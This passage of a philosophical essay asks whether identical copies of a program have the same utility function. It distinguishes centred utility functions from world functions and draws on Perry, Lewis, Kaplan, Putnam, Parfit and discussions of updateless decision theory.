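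In 2014, Armstrong used the same ideas to argue that selfishness is incomplete until we specify how an agent values worlds in which it doesn't exist. The agent could be indifferent to those worlds, or it could care about the person in them who most resembles it. Both attitudes fit what we ordinarily call selfish, and he thought it pointless to argue about which was correct. He also concluded that UDT makes selfish agents who don't know who they are behave like *copy-altruists*. *Anthropic Decision Theory III* uses this term for agents that don't mind whether they or their copy gets a chocolate bar, but would rather have it themselves than let a stranger have it. cousin_it's merged agents would be copy-altruists too, because they add only the utilities of copies they might have been.

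One critic proposed another selfish rule, under which an agent ignores worlds where it doesn't exist and averages over the people it might be in the rest. The agent would pay only 50 pence for Armstrong's coupon while it didn't know its name, but 67 pence once it learned that it was Sleeping Beauty or that it was Snow White. It would therefore turn down the coupon at 60 pence while knowing that it would want it whatever it found out. Armstrong replied that the rule mixes probability with utility and isn't really a utility function over states of the world. His reply suggests that some of what we call selfishness can't be expressed by the kind of function Skalse had in mind.

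### Whether selfish goals survive reflection

Armstrong believes that selfishness is unstable, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. Wei Dai drew a more cautious conclusion in 2023, when he listed problems that UDT had exposed and that he considered unsolved. The first was that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids this problem because its utility function takes whole worlds as input and doesn't refer to "me". But humans seem to have indexical values, and UDT doesn't explain what a selfish person should do about them.

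Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism, thought the problem was less serious. Agents in her theory can care only about their own observations, but when several copies exist at once, each values the others as much as itself. She did not regard this as a defect. She argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so an agent that fails to do so is irrational. She compared selfish copies to people who discount the future inconsistently. For example, someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but take the £100 when the thirtieth day comes. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about values. Such disagreement may be an accurate description of human psychology, but she thinks rational agents should settle it by negotiating internally, and so become a single coherent agent.

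Wei Dai was not persuaded that her approach had solved the problems on his list. He said he tended to be sceptical of new ideas in philosophy, where an approach that looks close to a final answer often turns out to raise further problems. He still described most of the list as wide open.

A commenter in the same discussion asked whether non-indexical values were any better, since an agent that updates on its observations can be inconsistent whatever it values. This seems right. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging deals in paperclips instead of dollars, an ordinary paperclip maker that sees tails will refuse to pay, although it would earlier have wanted to commit to paying. But copying alone doesn't change a paperclip maker's preferences. Offered one paperclip made by itself or two made by its twin, it prefers the two both before and after the copying. The selfish agent's preference,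 by contrast, changes when someone copies it and tells it which copy it is.

Kosoy's comparison is most convincing when there was a single agent before the copying. The egoist in Wei Dai's example had an interest in both of its successors, just as a person on the first day has an interest in what happens on the thirtieth. Two copies that a machine creates from a stored file have no such predecessor. Armstrong handles this case by assuming that it doesn't matter how a problem came about, so the copies should act as they would have if they had once been a single agent. A selfish copy that already knows which copy it is could reasonably reject this, since no earlier version of it agreed to act that way and doing so would only leave it worse off.

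Merging also achieves little if agents don't stay merged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Two copies that merged at startup would need this stability, because each will later learn which copy it is. A copy that then judged its goal by purely selfish standards would have a reason to change it back.

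## One function of the world and the agent's position in it

In many of the earlier examples, two copies worked toward different outcomes even though one description of a goal fitted both. Someone could treat that shared description as the copies' real utility function and answer yes to the original question. On this view, identical source code fixes a single function whose inputs are the state of the world and the agent's position in it. Copies that compete for ore have the same function but evaluate it from different positions.

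### Filling in the position

A *centred utility function* *U*(*w*, *i*) assigns a number to each pair of a world state *w* and a position *i*, which picks out one instance at one place and time. For the program that gathers ore, *U*(*w*, *i*) is the number of units on the tray at position *i*, so the state (7, 3) is worth 7 at A's position and 3 at B's. The position specifies the agent, which Robert Miles said was missing from the code. Fixing the position gives an ordinary function from states to numbers, which we can call that copy's *world function*. A's world function is *U*(*w*, A) and B's is *U*(*w*, B).

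The position only has to point to an instance, because the state of the world already includes the cables leading into it and the instructions it has received. The same method therefore works for the controllers in the two beds, one wired correctly and the other with its cables crossed. Let *r* be the deviation from the target that a controller reads, and *s* the deviation on the side of the bed that it heats or cools. All four controllers push up the centred function

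*U*(*w*, *i*) = −*r* · *s*.

In the correctly wired bed, *r* and *s* are the same, so this becomes −*x*² for the left controller and −*y*² for the right. In the crossed bed, it becomes −*xy* for both. We previously needed a different function for each bed, but one centred function covers both, and all four controllers share the same source code.

Two copies have the same world function if, for every state *w*,

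*U*(*w*, 1) = *m* · *U*(*w*, 2) + *n*, with *m* > 0.

For a paperclip maker, the position makes no difference, so *m* is 1 and *n* is 0. In other cases the condition is demanding. Suppose that each copy values its own ore fully and its twin's at a fraction *c*. A's world function is then *a* + *c* · *b*, and B's is *b* + *c* · *a*. For the first to equal *m* times the second plus a constant, the coefficients of *a* and *b* must match, so 1 = *mc* and *c* = *m*, which gives *c*² = 1. If *c* is 1, the copies have the same world function, and if *c* is −1, they have exactly opposite ones. Any other value gives them different functions. With *c* = 0.9, for example, both copies would prefer (6, 4) to (5, 4), but A would prefer (6, 4) to (4, 6), by 9.6 to 9.4, and B would prefer the reverse.

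### The rule and what it picks out

Kaplan's distinction between character and content has the same two-step structure. In *Demonstratives* (1977), he explains that a sentence's character determines its content in a given context, and that content determines a truth value in each possible circumstance. Similarly, a centred function determines a world function for a given position, and the world function assigns a number to each state. Two copies that each want resources for themselves have goals with the same character but different content.

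Kaplan objected to theories that simply added the speaker to a list with the world, the time and the place. In these theories, "I am here now" is false for most combinations of speaker, world, time and place, because most people are not at most places. But anyone who understands the sentence knows that nobody can utter it falsely. Kaplan concluded that these theories left out the special relationship between "I", "here" and "now".

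A copy's actions can change one input of a centred function, the state of the world, but not the other, which copy it is. In the state (3, 7), *U* is higher at B's position than at A's, but A can't move to B's position. It can only raise *U*(*w*, A) by changing *w*. So even if the program contains only the centred function, there is good reason to say that each copy optimises its world function.

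A shared character does explain behaviour. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, who turned out to be Perry himself. He had believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped, unless we added that he believed he was John Perry. Perry called an indexical *essential* when replacing it spoils the explanation in this way.

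In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), Perry gave an example with two people. If you and Perry both think "A bear is about to attack me", your thoughts share a character, and you both roll up in a ball. If you both think that a bear is about to attack Perry, your thoughts share a content, but he rolls up and you run for help.

Likewise, the copies with trays move alike but compete when each has the goal "fill my tray", and move differently but work together when both have the goal "fill A's tray". We therefore need a copy's centred function to predict how it will move, and both copies' world functions to predict whether they will compete.

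### Lewis's two gods

Philosophers often take beliefs and desires to be about propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, proposed that beliefs and desires are about properties instead. On this view, to believe something is to ascribe a property to yourself. If you believe a certain glue dissolves in acetone, you ascribe to yourself the property of living in a world where it does. If you believe you are on the fifth floor, you ascribe to yourself a property that some other people in the same world lack, so no set of worlds corresponds to it.

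Lewis imagined two gods who know exactly which world they live in and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something other than a proposition, because he already knows every true one.

Lewis applied the same reasoning to desire. Suppose the gods are so pleased with their world that they want to live in exactly that world, though neither minds which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he would not want any further proposition to be true. A centred function can represent this extra desire, but a function of only the state of the world can't, because the world is the same whichever god he is.

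According to Lewis, decision theory hardly changes if we replace worlds with *centred worlds*, which are worlds with one inhabitant marked. He took the idea from Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape a dog by getting onto a roof. In a world with many similar cats, one may be on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, so the cat can't simply want or fear that world; it wants to be the cat on the roof.

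Lewis showed how this affects a choice, using Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens knows he is either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or at Widener, where it is up. There is a lost amnesiac in each library. If both go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener does not, so the same world is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener. Suppose getting out counts as 1, staying lost counts as 0, and he thinks he is 70% likely to be at Stanford. Going down is then worth 0.7 and going up 0.3. He could not do this calculation with a world function, because he doesn't know which world function is his.

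Identical programs are in the same situation at startup. Until a copy receives input that indicates where it is, it can use only the centred function. This supports the view that the centred function belongs to the agent and that the world function results from adding facts about the agent's surroundings.

Lewis gave a more general argument using Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Lewis held that both men then have the same belief, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, although only Hume has it. In his view, we say what people believe in order to describe the states in their heads that cause their behaviour, so two heads in the same state should get the same description. He rejected the alternative that the two men believe different things because each man's belief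 is about himself, since beliefs would then depend on something outside the head.

The best philosophical argument for answering yes is that if we attribute utility functions to describe what is inside an agent and how it leads to action, then two internally identical copies should have the same utility function.

Lewis also discussed Perry's proposal that each belief has two objects. The first is a pair consisting of a person and a property ascribed to that person, and it differs between Heimson and Hume. The second is the rule that gives the pair for each believer, and it is the same for both. Lewis thought the proposal worked as well as his own but was needlessly complicated. Perry's scheme did make agreement easy to describe. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume, both ascribe being Hume to Heimson, although the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume.

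Lewis could explain this agreement in another way, but having both objects is convenient for utility functions. Suppose we hire a porter whose only goal is to fill A's tray. A and the porter want the same outcome and will cooperate, so they agree in the way Heimson and his psychiatrist do. A and B agree in the way Heimson and Hume do, and will compete.

### Common aims and different surroundings

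Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction between theories about what people ought to do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called a theory *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone common aims and *agent-relative* if it gives different people different aims. The theory that each person should make their own life go as well as possible is agent-relative. Everybody could accept this one theory, but it gives Ann the aim that Ann's life goes well and Bob the aim that Bob's does. If we count aims as Parfit does, two copies with the same centred function can have different aims, as Skalse concludes.

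Parfit was interested in cases where everyone successfully follows such a theory and the aims it gives them are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The selfish twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma are an example. He thought this was an objection to a moral theory, because a morality is meant for everyone to follow together, but that it didn't refute the self-interest theory, which is about what is rational for an individual. A designer who releases many copies of one program is more like a moralist. She has to consider what happens when all the copies run, and she can't assume the result will be good just because they share a centred function.

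Some goals depend on position without mentioning the agent. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth could have used the word in the same state of mind, but one was referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Putnam concluded that words like "water" have an unnoticed indexical component, because water is whatever is of the same kind as the water around here.

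We can extend Putnam's argument about meaning to desire. If both men want a tank of water, H₂O will satisfy one and XYZ will satisfy the other. Two copies of a program with the goal "as much water as possible" would likewise accumulate different compounds on the two planets. If the copies later met, and each could turn the other's compound into its own, they would conflict, even though their goal looks as non-indexical as making paperclips.

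Lewis accepted that the meanings of words might depend on our surroundings, but he denied that beliefs do. He thought such examples showed only that the meaning of a sentence is a poor guide to the belief it expresses. On his view, the duplicates could want the same thing, namely to have a tank of the liquid that fills the rivers where they live. That is a centred desire, so Putnam's example does not count against the view that identical agents share a centred function. But it suggests that more goals depend on position than we could tell from their wording.

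### Preference as a property of the code

Similar arguments appeared in online discussions of decision theory years before Skalse's post. One participant held that preference was a property of the source code, and that changing the code would change the preference to some extent. When another suggested that different programs might have the same preferences, the first replied that nearly any two different programs would differ in preference, because a program's preference was everything it did.

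His reply is about programs that differ, but if preference is a property of code, programs with the same code have the same preference. This is true of centred functions, provided the code determines one, but false of world functions. The participants did not need to distinguish the two kinds of function because they were not discussing copies in different places.

In another discussion, closer to Skalse's example, someone imagined two AIs that run identical algorithms and each try to monopolise all the resources on the planet. He granted that they were playing a zero-sum game, but thought there was a reasonable sense in which they were steering the future in the same direction. The person he was talking to disagreed, saying that a rule such as "if this agent is Alice's AI, maximise paperclips, and if it is Carol's AI, maximise staples" is a function that returns a direction, rather than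 a direction itself.

Rules like that one show that a shared centred function can be almost empty. Take any two agents, however different, with utility functions *u*₁ and *u*₂. We can always define

*U*(*w*, 1) = *u*₁(*w*) and *U*(*w*, 2) = *u*₂(*w*),

and then say that the agents share *U*. If sharing a centred function is to mean anything, we need to exclude functions that are merely lists of what each agent wants.

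One possible requirement is that swapping the two agents, along with everything each of them has, leaves the value unchanged. The ore function passes, because (7, 3) at A's position and (3, 7) at B's are both worth 7. The rule for Alice's and Carol's AIs fails, because in a world with ten paperclips and three staples, swapping the AIs changes neither number but changes the value from 10 to 3. However, a program that reads a name badge and then chooses between paperclips and staples would also pass, because the badges move with the agents. Two copies of it would share a centred function for much the same reason that two computers running the same interpreter do, and we could infer very little from this about what either copy would make.

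A shared function can also refer to different things without being a list. Vladimir Nesov made the earlier comparison between a goal that points to its own agent and a position in a computer's memory, in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*. His example was a file offset, a number that gives the position of some data in a file, and he added that it would still refer to the same data if we moved the whole computer. Moving a gatherer together with its tray and cables is like moving the computer, so the gatherer keeps its world function. Copying its code to a new tray is like copying the offset to another computer, so the copy gets a new world function.

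### Whether the disagreement is verbal

A centred function is not a utility function in Skalse's sense, because the only inputs to his functions are possible states of the world. Including the position in the state doesn't help, because the copies act on a shared state, which has no single position marked in it. When A moves onto its own tray five units that B would otherwise have taken, *U* rises by 5 at A's position and falls by 5 at B's. We can't say whether A has raised or lowered *U* until we choose a position.

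We can test whether a disagreement is verbal by banning the disputed phrase and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the phrase "the same utility function", one side can say that the copies share a centred function, and the other can say that their world functions differ. Both statements are true, and each side can accept the other's. The person who objected to the rule about paperclips and staples similarly conceded that the best meaning of "the same direction" was only a matter of definition, though he thought his own concept was useful.

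The choice of words still matters because when we hear that two agents have the same utility function, we normally expect them to work against each other only through ignorance or bad coordination. Game theorists distinguish *common-interest games*, in which every outcome is worth the same to all players, from *symmetric games*, which look the same to each player. Two copies with the same world function are in a common-interest game, while copies that share only a centred function, in similar surroundings, are in a symmetric game, which may be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Skalse's definition is better for deciding whether copies will cooperate, and it agrees with the ordinary meaning of a utility function.

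On the other hand, the centred function contains information that the world functions do not. Multiplying a copy's world function by 2 makes no difference to its choices. So if each copy knows where it is, we can't tell whether *U* gives one unit on A's tray the same value as one unit on B's. But suppose a copy doesn't know which it is, thinks both equally likely, and has to choose between putting one unit on A's tray and one and a half on B's:

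| | One unit for A | One and a half units for B |
|---|---|---|
| *U* counts units on either tray equally | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| *U* counts each unit on A's tray double | 1 | 0.75 |

With the first function the copy favours B, and with the second it favours A. After it learns its position, it chooses to put the ore on its own tray with either function. Describing the agents only by their world functions therefore leaves out a fact about how they behave. Skalse's opponents are right that the agent has something beyond its world function, and that identical copies share it.

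### Whether action needs an indexical

The case for centred functions relies partly on Perry's claim that we need indexicals to explain action. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected this claim in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They argued that Perry's examples are ordinary cases of a familiar problem that also arises with names. Lois Lane may run towards Superman and ignore Clark Kent, although they are the same man, so replacing one name with the other can spoil an explanation of what she does, even though neither name is an indexical.

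They also argued that an agent can act without thinking about itself, because a belief about the world can directly trigger one of the actions it is able to perform. For example, a gathering program might contain only the rule "if there is ore on the table, lift it", which doesn't represent the program or its tray.

In *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, Ball argues that minds that run as computations can't have indexical thoughts of a kind that would account for Perry's examples. He thinks our own minds plausibly run this way. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to find an essential indexical in a program.

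We can test the sceptical view in the mirror-symmetric room, where both copies receive identical inputs. Suppose their goal is to fill tray 7, which is A's, and not tray 8, which is B's. The numbers are on the undersides of the trays, where the cameras can't see them. We give both copies a complete map of the room. It shows every object and both copies but has no "you are here" dot. Lewis compared knowledge of the world to such a map.

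The copies still issue the same commands. If both load the nearest tray, A fills tray 7 and B fills tray 8. If both carry ore across the room, B fills tray 7 and A fills tray 8. Either way, one of them fills the wrong tray, and adding detail to the map doesn't change this. Cappelen and Dever could explain A's success by saying that the belief "tray 7 is empty" triggers loading the nearest tray. But B has the same belief and trigger, so it loads the nearest tray too. To get both copies to fill tray 7, we have to give them different inputs, such as a dot on each map marking that copy's position.

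This is a reply to the claim that position is unimportant, but it doesn't prove that the copies need indexical thoughts. The dot might trigger a different action in each copy without either copy representing itself. A defender of Perry could call any state that has this effect indexical, and the sceptics could refuse, so that part of the disagreement may be verbal too.

Cappelen and Dever also objected that Lewis's explanation depends entirely on self-ascription, which he left unexplained, and that his new account of what we believe contributes nothing to it. Holton (2005) had already separated these two parts of Lewis's account and noted that Lewis said much more about properties than about self-ascription, though Holton considered both equally significant.

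The objection also applies to centred functions. *U*(*w*, *i*) doesn't give a copy a target unless something fills in the copy's own position rather than its twin's. A program's hardware can do this, because A's commands go to A's arm, which loads A's tray. No thought about A is necessary. A program with the rule "if there is ore on the table, lift it" fills different trays in different places just as reliably as one that contains the word "me". The sceptics could therefore be right about indexicals without undermining Skalse's conclusion, which requires only that the effects of running a program depend on where it runs.

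### Where the copies differ

The table shows how both kinds of function apply to the main examples. The copies share a centred function in every row, so we can't use that to predict which copies will come into conflict. For the row on instructions, we assume that each program adopts what its user wants as its goal. If both programs treated their instructions as evidence about what a single company wanted, they would share both functions, as the paperclip makers do. Copies that had merged their goals at startup would also share both.

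| Where the difference enters | Example | Shared centred function | World functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Two copies gather ore, each for itself | Units on the tray at this position | Different |
| Wiring | Two thermostats in one room read different sensors | Closeness of this sensor's reading to 20 degrees | Different |
| Evidence | Two paperclip makers send one truck to different mines | Number of paperclips, wherever the agent is | The same |
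| Instruction | One assistant serves Ann and the other serves Bob | What this assistant's user wants | Different if the users want different things |
| Role | AlphaZero plays both White and Black | Result for the side this player is on | Exactly opposed |
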